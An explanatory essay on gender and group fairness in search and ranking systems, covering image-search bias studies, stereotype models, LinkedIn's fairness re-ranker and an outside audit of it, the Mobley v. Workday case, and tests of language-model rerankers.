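Google and other companies changed their results for some occupations after researchers reported gender bias. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah tested how thorough the changes were by adding a country to the query. According to the University of Washington, where they worked, a search for "CEO" returned men and women in proportions that matched current statistics, but "CEO + United States" returned fewer women. If those statistics already describe American executives, adding the country should not change the proportions. Similar queries produced highly skewed results on Baidu,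 Naver and Yandex.

This pattern is what one would expect if engineers had corrected the famous queries without changing the ranking method, but outsiders can't inspect the code to confirm it. A useful test of any claimed repair is to reword the query and see whether the improvement remains.

Feng and Shah designed three algorithms that reorder the pictures an engine has already found, and these reduced the bias in both simulated and real data. Dash tried a similar approach on 100 pictures for each of ten occupations and got fairer rankings with competitive relevance. But reordering can't change how many of the pictures show women. If 11 of 100 do, an algorithm can put all 11 in the top 40, raising the share there to about 27%, but the other 60 pictures will then all show men.

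Other researchers would reject the repaired page even for the plain query "CEO". In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang found severe gender bias in both kinds of image search model they examined. They treat an imbalance in the results for a gender-neutral query as a problem in itself, which in effect makes an even split the target, so a page that matched the employment statistics would fail their test.

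A more recent study, *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), analysed far more pictures, over a million in total. About 64% of the Google images and over 70% of the Wikipedia images were of males, according to figures Guilbeault gave to The Fuller Project, a news organization. Women were substantially more underrepresented in images than in text, public opinion or US census data. Neuroscience News reports that the tilt towards men was over four times stronger in Google's images than in the text of Google News.

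If the pictures are more skewed than people's beliefs, search engines can't be defended on the grounds that they only reflect what people already think. Guilbeault and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people who searched for images showed more bias afterwards than people who looked at text, and the difference lasted well after the search. This result makes the small, immediate effect in the 2015 study harder to dismiss.

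A page can also have the right number of women and still misrepresent them. Scimex's *AI picks up gender and age stereotypes found online* describes a later study by Guilbeault and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, that analyzed nearly 1.4 million images from five platforms. Across occupations and social roles, the women looked younger than the men. A page for "CEO" with 27 women per 100 pictures could meet its target while showing women in their thirties and men in their fifties. Checking one trait at a time can miss this, as with the older women hidden in the hiring totals.

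### What makes a portrayal a stereotype?

Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, give two mathematical definitions of stereotyping. In the first, people generalize from a single well-known member of a group, the *exemplar*. If p is a list of numbers describing a person and c describes the exemplar, the person appears as

p′ = (1 − α)p + αc

At α = 0 there is no stereotyping, and at α = 1 everyone in the group looks like the exemplar. Suppose three women executives are aged 35, 45 and 60, and the youngest is the exemplar. With α = 0.5 they appear to be 35, 40 and 47.5, so their average age falls from about 47 to 41 and the age range halves. The distortion can also affect only some traits.

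If the exemplar is an average member of the group, the group's average stays the same and only the variety within the group shrinks, so an audit of averages would find no problem. At α = 1 everyone gets the group average, just as everyone in one cell of a simple score gets that cell's average.

The second definition, which Abbasi and colleagues take from work by Bordalo and others, starts from what is distinctive about a group. The *representativeness* of a type t is how much more common it is in group G than among everyone else:

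R(t) = P(t | G) / P(t | not G)

People then overestimate the types with high values:

perceived P(t | G) = P(t | G) × R(t)^ρ / Σₛ P(s | G) × R(s)^ρ

The sum runs over all the types, and ρ sets the strength of the distortion. Suppose 6% of women and 1% of men are nurses, so nurses are six times as common among women. The perceived share of women who are nurses is then 29% with ρ = 1 and 72% with ρ = 2.

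The most common kind of woman in this example isn't a nurse, so the most common member of a group and the most stereotyped one can be quite different. The proposal has to keep a search engine from returning only the most common kind of woman, which would leave out the nurses, and from learning stereotyped beliefs, which would make it show far too many nurses.

Abbasi and colleagues also show that a stereotype in the data can affect later decisions by models trained on that data. To undo the distortion, they assume that the two groups are alike, which is again the "we're all equal" view. If male executives are also 35, 45 and 60, the women's age range in the distorted data is half the men's, so α must be 0.5, and algebra then recovers the exemplar and the women's true ages. But if the women really are younger or more alike in age, the same calculation will produce false ages for them.

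The formulas leave out who holds the stereotype and where. Davani and Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations*, want evaluators to record the target group, the attribute, the relationship between them, the group that perceives it, and the context. The same image results might confirm a stereotype in one country and contradict one in another.

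### Two auditors, opposite verdicts

Auditors can disagree about the same system because there are many ways to measure stereotypes. *Fairness with Respect to Stereotype Predictors* (Navon, Reingold and Shen, 2025) brings a broad class of auditors into one framework as *stereotype predictors*. It matches fairness with respect to these predictors to existing notions of group fairness. It also offers guidance on choosing one predictor or a set, and provides algorithms for meeting the resulting requirements. The link to group fairness suggests that anyone who adopts several predictors should check whether the requirements are compatible.

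Image generators provide a clear example of incompatible demands. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compares 100 pictures per role from each of three generators with the people who actually hold those roles in American hospitals. The hospital leadership figures below are the percentages of men, and the last two rows are averages calculated from them:

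| | DALL-E | Midjourney | Imagen | Real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 100% | 96% | 68% | 73% |
| Chief financial officers | 100% | 84% | 42% | 65% |
| Chief medical officers | 100% | 91% | 53% | 86% |
| Chief nursing officers | 46% | 7% | 38% | 9% |
| Average distance from real share | 28 points | 12 points | 22 points | 0 |
| Average distance from an even split | 39 points | 41 points | 10 points | 29 points |

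An auditor who wants pictures to match the workforce would rank Midjourney first, even though it exaggerates the male majority in three of the four roles. An auditor who wants an even split between men and women would rank Imagen first and Midjourney last. Imagen's share of men is close to the real one for chief executives, but four times the real one for chief nursing officers.

No generator could satisfy both auditors. If it shows the same share of men in every role, its errors for chief executives and chief nursing officers must add up to at least 64 percentage points, by the same arithmetic as Zhao and Gordon's lower bound. An even split, for example, is off by 23 points for chief executives and 41 for chief nursing officers.

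In February 2024, Google's Gemini assistant produced pictures of racially diverse groups when users asked for German soldiers of the Second World War or America's founding fathers. Google suspended Gemini's pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Variety in pictures of "a CEO" affects which of many real possibilities a viewer sees, but in pictures of Wehrmacht soldiers it gives a false impression of who they were and can obscure the racism of the regime they served.

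Language models can also err by treating groups alike when they should distinguish between them. US law on compulsory military service, for instance, treats men and women differently, so a model that treats them alike gets the law wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues call the ability to avoid this mistake *difference awareness*. They wrote roughly 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested whether ten models distinguished between groups when they should and avoided doing so when they shouldn't. Existing methods for reducing bias sometimes made the models perform worse.

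Their questions separate matters of fact from matters of value, which also helps with search. Whether the draft applies to women is a matter of fact, and a search engine can get it wrong. How many women should appear in results for "CEO" is partly a matter of value, so we can't settle it completely with workforce data.

### Can a search engine stay neutral?

Phillips-Brown (2023), in *Algorithmic neutrality*, defines a search engine that aims at relevance as neutral only if no other value affects its ranking. The paper argues that some other value must always affect it, so a company cannot avoid choosing a target by ranking on relevance alone.

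Suppose a search engine has to rank two pages about hurricanes. One explains in detail how they form, and also covers forest fires and the little-known Hurricane Hortense. The other explains hurricanes only briefly, but covers tornadoes, which are more similar to hurricanes than forest fires are, and Hurricane Katrina, which is a more popular topic than Hortense. To rank one page above the other, the engine needs weights for informativeness, popularity and similarity. The aim of being relevant doesn't determine these weights, so the operator has to choose them for some other reason, even if it is only that they are easy to compute.

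Phillips-Brown accepts that a searcher's purpose can supply the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed at all. Someone with the priest's question needs different pages from someone who wants to know why robbers choose banks. But Phillips-Brown points out that some searchers are just exploring. A child who has just heard of hurricanes has no purpose precise enough to settle the weights, and neither does someone who types "CEO" out of curiosity.

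Choosing at random doesn't settle the question either, because the result depends on what is given an equal chance. Suppose a news outlet will interview one of six election candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans. If it gives each person an equal chance, the chance of picking a Democrat is only one in three. If it gives each party an equal chance, each Democrat is twice as likely to be picked as each Republican. The "CEO" page has the same problem. Drawing at random from American chief executives gives 27% women, drawing from existing pictures might give 11%, and tossing a coin between the sexes gives 50%.

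Phillips-Brown assumes, without argument, that there is no correct way to weigh the dimensions of relevance, and some philosophers disagree. The dispute may not matter much for search engines, because even if correct weights exist, nobody knows what they are, and an operator still has to choose weights.

Phillips-Brown argues that complaints about bias can be worthwhile even if no engine is neutral, and distinguishes two kinds of bias. An engine has one kind, *failing-on-its-own-terms bias*, if it systematically departs from its own aim. In July 2022, four large search engines returned sexualized pages for "Filipina girls". Those pages are useless to a student researching the role of Filipina girls in civil rights movements. For that purpose the engines failed at their own aim, and their operators can't put all the blame on the web or on other users.

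*Other-values bias* means that something besides relevance affects the ranking. Every search engine has it, but people can still object to particular values. They can also object when a value *overrides* relevance, putting a less relevant page above a more relevant one, rather than deciding the order only where relevance doesn't. The European Union fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, which Google placed at the top while rivals appeared on the fourth page or later.

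The "Filipina girls" case is harder than Phillips-Brown suggests, because an engine often can't tell whether the searcher is the student or someone looking for a date. A results page that is ideal for one will fail the other, but an operator can avoid a page that serves only one of them. The example therefore supports mixing results at least as much as it supports better ranking.

Whether a ranking is biased also depends on what the engine is for. In December 2016, the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page denying it. Phillips-Brown thinks this was the correct result for an engine designed only for relevance, since a false answer can be relevant. An engine designed for both relevance and credibility should rank the page far lower, as Google later did. Similarly, showing 11% women for "CEO" is a failure if the operator aims to match the share of women among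 American chief executives, but not if it aims to match the share on the web. Auditors can test for this more precisely when operators publish their targets.

### Mirror, mix or let the searcher choose

Kay and colleagues describe three designs: one exaggerates stereotypes, one matches the workforce, and one balances the sexes. The researchers decline to choose between them, but their data allow a rough comparison for a job that is 27% female, such as chief executive.

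Raising the share of women in the pictures from 11% to 27% would shift viewers' estimates by about one percentage point, towards the truth if they had believed the skewed pictures. Raising it further to 50% would shift them another 1.6 points, away from the truth. It would also lower the odds of a higher quality rating by about a sixth, though the margin of error is wide. On these figures, matching the workforce has the better short-term case. The case for an even split has to rest on something else, such as the hope that girls who see women running companies will consider doing it. Kay and colleagues suggest that if perceptions did change over time, people might also come to rate balanced pages more highly.

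A weakness of mirroring is that small groups often disappear from the results. If an engine drew ten pictures at random from the chief executives of the S&P 500, it would have a 54% chance of showing no women. A group that makes up 1% of a profession would be missing from about nine in ten pages of ten pictures. The engine can reduce the problem by varying its results between searches, as Biega and colleagues do to distribute attention more fairly, but anyone who searches only once will probably still see nobody from that group.

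Letting searchers choose accommodates their different purposes. Someone preparing a talk on corporate boards could ask for S&P 500 executives, and someone designing a careers leaflet could ask for an even mix. But many people will never change the setting, so the operator still has to pick a default. Personalizing the results would remove the need for a setting, but it would also show people with strong stereotypes pictures that confirm them.

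The best default seems to depend on whether the query has a factual answer. For "German soldiers in 1943" or "S&P 500 CEOs", the engine should show the people the query describes. For an open query such as "CEO", the real range of people in the job is a sensible starting point, provided the engine considers age, dress and role as well as sex, and mixes the pictures starting with the top results. Such a page would meet both halves of the proposal, because a representative sample of a group includes more than its most common type of member. Sorting and biased source material cause results to repeat that type.

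An even split goes further than the proposal requires. An operator may have good reasons to want one, but it should avoid implying that the page reflects the actual mix of women and men in the job. A caption giving the actual share of women would let a balanced page offer varied examples without misinforming anyone. A written answer, such as a Google AI Overview, could include the figure in a sentence.

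## Have deployed search systems treated groups equally?

Outsiders can check a search engine more easily when its operator has published a fairness target. LinkedIn published one in 2019 for Recruiter, the product employers use to search members' profiles. LinkedIn says 1.1 million companies use Recruiter and hire seven people a minute through it. The company also published its own test results, and in 2025 university researchers released an audit they had done without its permission.

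### A floor and a ceiling at every rank

Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the method LinkedIn adopted. It works in four steps:

1. The search engine retrieves everyone who matches the recruiter's criteria and counts the men and women among them. If 40% are women, the target share for women is 40%.
2. A model scores each candidate by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire.
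3. For a group with target share p, the number of its members in the top k must be at least pk rounded down and at most pk rounded up. This applies at every rank k.
4. An algorithm called DetGreedy fills the list from the top, considering only the best remaining candidate from each group. If a group is about to fall below its floor, its candidate gets the place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest scorer from any group still under its ceiling.

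Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women and every man outscores every woman. The first five places are then filled like this:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women allowed so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Most women allowed so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Candidate chosen | Man | Man | Woman | Man | Woman |

The pattern repeats every five places, so a page of 25 has exactly ten women. If every woman outscored every man instead, the order would be woman, man, woman, man, man. Scores still determine who comes first, but at every point in the list each group's count is less than one person away from its target.

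That fraction matters at the top of the page. In the first pattern, the women on a page of 25 get 17% less exposure than the men, as measured by the DCG curve. For the six software engineering applicants, DetGreedy produces the same alternating list as the fixed quota, with a man first.

Geyik and colleagues prove that DetGreedy always meets its floors with two or three groups, but it can fail with four. If two groups have targets of 40% and two have 10%, the best candidates from the small groups may take the first two places. Both large groups must then have a place by rank three, but only one place is left. LinkedIn used DetGreedy only for gender, but a site that wanted to protect combinations such as older women would need one of the paper's other algorithms.

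The target also depends on who gets into the pool. Geyik and colleagues argue that matching the pool amounts to equal opportunity if we assume that everyone who meets the search criteria is qualified. But if a qualified woman leaves a keyword off her profile, the search never retrieves her. Her absence lowers the target for women, so it doesn't show up as a shortfall.

### What LinkedIn's test found

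To measure shortfalls, LinkedIn compares a group's share of the top k with its target share:

Skew@k = ln(share of the top k / target share)

*MinSkew@k* is the lowest skew of any group, so it describes whichever group is worst off in that search. If men are 40% of the matching candidates but only 20 of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.5), or about −0.69. (The paper prints −0.3 for this example, which is the base-10 logarithm, although its definition uses the natural one.)

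In 2018, LinkedIn tested the re-ranker for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, showing re-ranked results to a randomly chosen half. Average MinSkew at rank 100 rose from −0.259 to −0.011. If these are natural logarithms, the under-represented sex went from 77% of its target share to 99%. With a target of 40 women in the top 100, that would be a rise from about 31 women to almost 40. If LinkedIn used base 10 here too, the shares would be 55% and 97%.

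The proportion of searches that met the floor at every rank rose from 33% to 95%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted each changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranker to all Recruiter users.

So employers seem to have lost little or nothing, as one would expect if the re-ranker mostly swapped people with similar scores. The benefit to women is less clear. More women appeared near the top, but the reported results count messages in total, not by the recipient's sex, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women.

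### LinkedIn's second standard

Four years later, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) described a different default for LinkedIn in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*. They divide fairness into "equal AI treatment", which they expect of every model, and "product equity", which covers wider efforts to improve outcomes for disadvantaged groups. When a model allocates scarce opportunities, equal treatment means predictive parity, which they define for scores as sufficiency. They place the 2019 re-ranker under product equity.

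A site that checked only one of the two standards could miss a serious failure of the other. Suppose a search returns 80 men and 20 women, and a given score means the same for both sexes. Predictive parity holds even if all 20 women are on the last page. The re-ranker would put about four women on every page of 20, but it would do so even if the model scored every woman far too low, because it mostly compares women with other women.

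LinkedIn found that "People Also Viewed", a feature that recommends profiles, violated predictive parity. Among members with the same score, women later formed more connections than men, so the model was underrating women. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues looked for a cause and tried repairs that didn't use gender, but eventually chose one that did.

They concede that predictive parity can preserve the status quo. If members of a group have rarely used the site, a model may give all of them low scores, and a strong candidate among them never gets the chance to show that the score was too low. They suggest setting aside a small share of sessions, such as 5%, to display candidates the model may have underrated. Another product equity measure is a "diversity nudge", which alerts recruiters that a group is underrepresented in their results and suggests broader search terms.

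### The outside audit

For *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025), Behzad, Devic and colleagues ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. Forty of the searches were plain job titles such as "civil engineer". The other 38 were detailed combinations of skills and titles that a language model drafted from real job postings. For the detailed searches, the researchers tried to retrieve the whole list of candidates to compare the top with the full pool. They never saw a diversity nudge in any of the searches.

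In the detailed searches, women were underrepresented in the top 25 on nearly every query. On average, their share of the first page was 4.6 percentage points below their share of the pool, or about one woman too few per page. The gap was smaller at lower ranks, and the researchers describe the results as having essentially no gender skew after about rank 75.

Their other figures need more careful reading:

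| | Top 25 | Top 50 | Top 75 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average MinSkew | −0.360 | −0.278 | −0.247 | −0.213 |
| The same, as a share of the target | 70% | 76% | 78% | 81% |
| Women's average skew, job titles | −0.253 | −0.111 | −0.109 | −0.104 |
| Women's average skew, detailed searches | −0.144 | −0.095 | −0.093 | −0.090 |
| Women's average skew, random order | −0.105 | −0.089 | −0.100 | −0.072 |

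At rank 100, the worst-off sex had 81% of its target share, compared with the 99% LinkedIn reported in 2019. That seems to contradict the claim of little skew after rank 75, partly because MinSkew measures whichever sex did worse in each search, so it is negative even when chance favours men and women equally often. If you shuffled a large pool that was 30% women, MinSkew at rank 100 would average about −0.10. The real figure is about twice that, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. However, women's average skew is close to what random ordering would produce from rank 50 onwards. The clearest evidence of a disadvantage for women is therefore on the first page, especially in job-title searches.

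The disadvantage also depended on the job. Women were scarce in the early ranks for "software developer" and "construction manager", while men were scarce for "human resources manager" and "interior designer". The gaps looked larger when the researchers used the national workforce as the target instead of the top 200 results, a difficulty that also arises with pictures of chief executives.

Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still uses some re-ranking based on demographics, because the gaps shrink further down the ranking. This is weak evidence, since the top 100 of a pool of 111 people has to resemble the pool however they are ranked, and six of the eight most complete searches had fewer than 200 candidates. A working minimum would also have kept women closer to their target. With a target of 30%, the 2019 rule requires at least seven women in the top 25, which is 93%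 of their share, whereas the worst-off sex in the audit averaged 70% of its share. LinkedIn may have changed its method, or its gender labels and candidate pool may differ from the researchers'.

### Why some early disparity is unavoidable

The top of a list contains too few people to match most targets exactly. In the top three, a group's share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. If women are 10% of the pool, LinkedIn's rule lets men fill the first nine places. Putting a woman first would overrepresent women by more than the rule overrepresents men.

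Behzad and colleagues therefore calculated the smallest skew that any ranking could achieve at each rank and subtracted it from the skew they observed. Women were still well short of their target at the top, so rounding explains only part of the gap. The limit from rounding also applies only to a single list. If LinkedIn varied the order between searches, as with the coin toss for the six applicants, women could hold first place in 10% of searches.

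### Guessing who belongs to which group

The researchers had no record of anyone's gender or race, so they inferred both from names. For gender, they looked up first names in US Social Security records and used commercial services for names that weren't there. Two of the researchers labeled 5,700 profiles by hand, using full names and any profile pictures, and the automatic labels matched 95% of the hand labels.

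Race was much harder to infer from names. Software that sorted names into four racial categories agreed with the human labels only 65.5% of the time. Using just two categories, "non-Hispanic white" and "other", raised agreement to 72%, and even the two human labelers agreed with each other only 88% of the time.

Errors like these tend to make real gaps look smaller. Suppose 28% of the labels are wrong in each of the two racial categories, regardless of rank. A true shortfall of 20 percentage points would then appear as about nine, because many of the people counted in each group belong to the other. With 5% of gender labels wrong, the same shortfall would appear as 18. The audit found no consistent pattern by race, but it could easily have missed one with labels this poor.

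LinkedIn has a similar problem, since only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity. It estimates the rest from surnames, locations and the answers it does have. The estimates are probabilities, which LinkedIn encrypts, adds up to measure fairness across a group, and then discards. This protects members' privacy and avoids giving anyone a possibly wrong label, but it also means LinkedIn can't use the estimates to re-rank people.

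The audit's access was limited too. The full version of Recruiter costs many thousands of dollars a year and requires a meeting with LinkedIn, so the researchers used Recruiter Lite, at $170 a month. It displays at most 1,000 candidates per search and hides people outside the account holder's extended network, which the researchers estimate at 4.5 million members. One search hid 541 of 993 candidates. The main comparisons leave out searches with more than 15% of candidates missing, and the strictest use only 12 searches with less than 1% missing. LinkedIn's spam and identity checks also prevented the researchers from testing matched fake profiles. The audit can therefore show that women ranked lower than their share of the pool would suggest, but it can't show why they did.

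### Candidates who come and go

A recruiter may return to a search several times before contacting anyone, so Behzad and colleagues repeated many of their searches over five consecutive days. They measured *churn*, the share of a group's top-k members on one day who had dropped out of the top k by a later day.

Women's churn was about seven percentage points higher than men's in the top 25 and about four points higher in the top 50. The difference was not significant at ranks 75 or 100. In the job-title searches, 81% of the women on the first page were no longer on it four days later, compared with 73% of the men. Differences by race were not significant.

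High churn can be fair, because recruiters want to see new people and rotation gives more candidates a turn on the first page. Some candidates may also have disappeared because they found a job, which the audit couldn't detect. But if women stay on the first page for less time than men, a recruiter who returns a few days later is less likely to find the women they saw before than the men.

The extra churn may be a side effect of the ranking gap rather than a separate kind of unfairness. If the women on the first page tend to be near the bottom, they will drop off it more often than the men above them when scores change slightly. The researchers found no link between a group's size and its churn, so they ruled out the simpler explanation that women's churn is higher because there are fewer of them.

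### Google's college results by neighbourhood

Search systems can also treat searchers unequally. The sociologists Lincoln Quillian and Carson Phillips of Northwestern University studied Google's results for people looking for a college. Over eight weeks in December 2023 and January 2024, they simulated searches from every US zip code with more than 100 residents, according to the Washington Monthly. They graded the colleges in the results by completion rates, loan defaults, graduates' earnings and social mobility, then compared the results with census data on each area.

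Searches from affluent areas were up to three times more likely to return the colleges with the best outcomes. Colleges with poor outcomes made up 30% of the results in areas with household incomes of $50,000, but less than 10% in areas with incomes above $150,000. The researchers found similar differences in 2025 when they tested Google's AI summaries.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company shows locally relevant results but that its systems "don't personalize results in this way based on inferred income levels". That may well be true, but location can stand in for income, just as browsing history can stand in for gender, so an engine that favours nearby colleges can give poorer students worse results without estimating anyone's income. Quillian and Phillips attribute 40% to 80% of the pattern to geography. They think click rates, personal data and colleges' advertising also contribute,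 although simulated searches don't draw on a real student's history.

Favouring nearby results works badly for a strong student who could move, though it makes sense for restaurants and for students who have to live at home. Researchers at Stanford and Harvard found in 2013 that, after financial aid, selective colleges typically cost low-income students less than non-selective ones, and many of these students never learn this. A results page that mixed strong national options with local ones would help them, and Google could show it to everyone without knowing their income or race.

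### Can a site use group labels to re-rank people?

LinkedIn's re-ranker needs group labels. It can place a man below a woman with a lower score because he is a man, and he might reasonably call that sex discrimination. US employment law recognizes two kinds of claim. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of their group, and *disparate impact* means using an apparently neutral practice that disadvantages a group without adequate justification. (Singh and Joachims borrowed these names for their exposure rules, but the legal meanings are different.) A company that re-ranks people by sex to avoid a disparate impact claim may expose itself to a disparate treatment claim.

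LinkedIn can argue that its target only gives each sex its share of the people who match the search. That is a better defence than an even split would have, but it doesn't resolve the objection of a man who lost his place. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues write that, from a legal and policy perspective, there are no clear processes for repairs that rely on demographic data. LinkedIn's policy is to use such data for repairs only as a last resort, when the benefits outweigh the risks, and to keep affirmative action out of its equal-treatment repairs. Using demographic data to measure a gap seems easier to defend than using it to change someone's rank, because measuring a gap doesn't move anyone down the list.

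The leading American case on hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns disparate impact. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use its screening tools and received no offers. In July 2024, the court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims proceed, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025).

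One of the disputed tools compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Mobley alleges that another tool learns when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends them less often, according to the court order reproduced in Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If so, the software would be accurately predicting employers' preferences and passing on their prejudice, the possibility Singh and Joachims raised in their footnote.

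In May 2025 the court let people aged 40 or over join a nationwide age discrimination claim against Workday. Mobley had to meet only a low bar for this step, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) points out. More than 15,000 people have joined. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law in June 2026, and in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law.

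On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that made none of the hiring decisions, and argues that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence its AI ever scored them. It also notes that applicants reported the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that hadn't switched on a disputed feature as from the 112 that had.

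That comparison shows little, because most applicants for most jobs hear nothing or are turned down. A test of disparate impact would compare how often the software gave good ratings to older and younger applicants, or how each group's chances changed when an employer started using it. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the case contain no ages. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone, and it will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

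## What changes when a language model ranks the results or writes the answer?

Search companies use language models in three places. A model can reorder the results of an ordinary search, and the user still sees a list. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a search collects passages and the model writes an answer from them. A written answer can also fill the top of the results page, so many people never reach the links. The fairness definitions for ranked lists apply to a reordered list with little difficulty. They need adapting when a model reads the list, and most of them don't apply to a single written answer.

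### Reordering a list

A model that reorders search results is a *reranker*. *Pointwise* rerankers score one document at a time. *Listwise* rerankers read several documents together and return an order. The rules about prefixes, exposure and pairs apply to both kinds, but nobody can check the calibration of a listwise reranker that returns only an order.

Some newer rerankers write out their reasoning before they judge a document. This could help fairness if it leads the model to consider more kinds of relevant material, or it could produce confident justifications for a skewed choice. In March 2026, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang compared three reasoning rerankers with three others in *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*

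They used data from the 2022 Fair Ranking Track of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. The documents are English Wikipedia articles. Each query represents a WikiProject, a group of volunteer editors who look after a topic, and an article counts as relevant if the project has tagged it. The data also include eight attributes, among them the gender and occupation of the people in biographies, the location of an article's subject, and where its sources come from.

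The track's fairness measure is *Attention-Weighted Rank Fairness* (AWRF):

AWRF = 1 − d(P, Q)

P is the share of exposure each group gets and Q is the target share. The target gives equal weight to the groups' shares of the relevant articles and their shares of the world's population, so it is half a mirror and half a correction. The distance d is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With M as the average of P and Q, it is

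d(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result runs from 0 to 1, with 1 as a perfect match, but unequal lists can still score high. With a target of half men and half women, the sorted list of six software engineering applicants scores 0.98, despite its 45% gap in exposure. A list with no women scores 0.69.

Samuel and his co-authors used several starting lists because one would have taught them little. The table shows two of them, a keyword search with queries that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as natural phrases and a near-ideal list with plenty of relevant articles to choose from. Relevance is measured by nDCG, which is DCG divided by the best possible DCG, and both measures cover the top ten results.

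| Reranker | Reasoning model? | Relevance, keyword search | AWRF, keyword search | Relevance, near-ideal list | AWRF, near-ideal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.540 | 0.336 | 0.886 | 0.352 |
| RankZephyr | No | 0.760 | 0.338 | 0.972 | 0.353 |
| RankLLaMA | No | 0.526 | 0.337 | 0.825 | 0.345 |
| MonoT5 | No | 0.721 | 0.343 | 1.000 | 0.345 |
| ReasonRank | Yes | 0.712 | 0.338 | 1.000 | 0.350 |
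| Rank1 | Yes | 0.721 | 0.344 | 0.996 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-Reranker | Yes | 0.617 | 0.337 | 0.923 | 0.350 |

Most rerankers made the results much more relevant, but none noticeably changed fairness. Reasoning made no clear difference. Rewriting the queries more than doubled the relevance of the keyword search, from 0.247 to 0.540, but barely changed its fairness score (AWRF), which went from 0.338 to 0.336.

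Samuel and colleagues also tested statistically whether reranked lists were as fair as the originals, treating differences of up to 0.05 as equivalent. But every average AWRF they report lies between 0.333 and 0.353, a range less than half that margin, so the test was almost certain to find the lists equivalent.

The measure itself may have masked differences. Single attributes score far higher than the overall figure of about 0.35, probably because the overall figure compares combinations of attributes, and ten articles can cover very few of them. If a target were spread evenly over just 50 combinations, no list of ten articles could score above 0.39.

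For single attributes, the paper reports only AWRF multiplied by relevance, and it calls the reasoning models slightly fairer based on that product. Dividing out relevance changes the order. For the location of an article's subject, RankLLaMA moves from the lowest score, 0.72, to the highest, about 0.88, while ReasonRank stays at 0.82 and becomes the lowest. The more relevant lists were, if anything, less balanced geographically. This calculation is approximate because the paper averages over queries, but the same division recovers the overall AWRF figures to within 0.003.

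A reranker is unlikely to fix this unprompted because its developers trained it only on relevance, an article's text often doesn't mention a country, and the reranker can't add articles that the first search missed. All the prompts were neutral, so the experiment didn't test what happens when someone asks the model to balance the list. The rerankers were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

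### Changing only the identity on a CV

Group averages can't show whether a model would rank the same person differently under another name. LinkedIn's identity checks kept outside researchers from testing this with matched profiles, but a company can test its own software. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate such tests. Most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

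1. A language model writes CVs with no name, age or other sign of identity. Some fit the job and some don't, so the test can catch unfair promotion as well as unfair demotion.
2. The model rewrites each CV in nine versions that keep the qualifications but add cues about sex and ethnic origin, age, distance from the job, languages and disability.
3. Another model extracts the job-related facts, such as role, skills and education. The matching software turns these into a list of numbers and ranks candidates by how close theirs are to the job description's.
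4. The auditor compares each candidate's score and rank with those of the original version.

In their example, with five jobs and 100 candidates for each, the added cues raised average scores by between 0.001 and 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. Candidates moved by four or five places on average. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, none failed and four were flagged for investigation. One of the four concerned a version that presented candidates as older, disabled women, who moved the most, by 5.3 places. The other three concerned ranking quality, and identity can't have caused one of those because it was for the original CVs.

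These results offer limited reassurance, because the software ranked each version only against CVs of the same version. If it took 0.1 off every disabled candidate's score, their order among themselves would stay the same and every check based on rank would pass. The average scores rule out a penalty that large here, but the test did not rank different kinds of candidates in one list, as a recruiter would see them.

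The thresholds also obscure some changes in the top ten. At most 3.2% of the 100 candidates moved into or out of it, which is below the 5% limit, but most candidates were never near it. Of those in the top ten, up to 16% lost their places.

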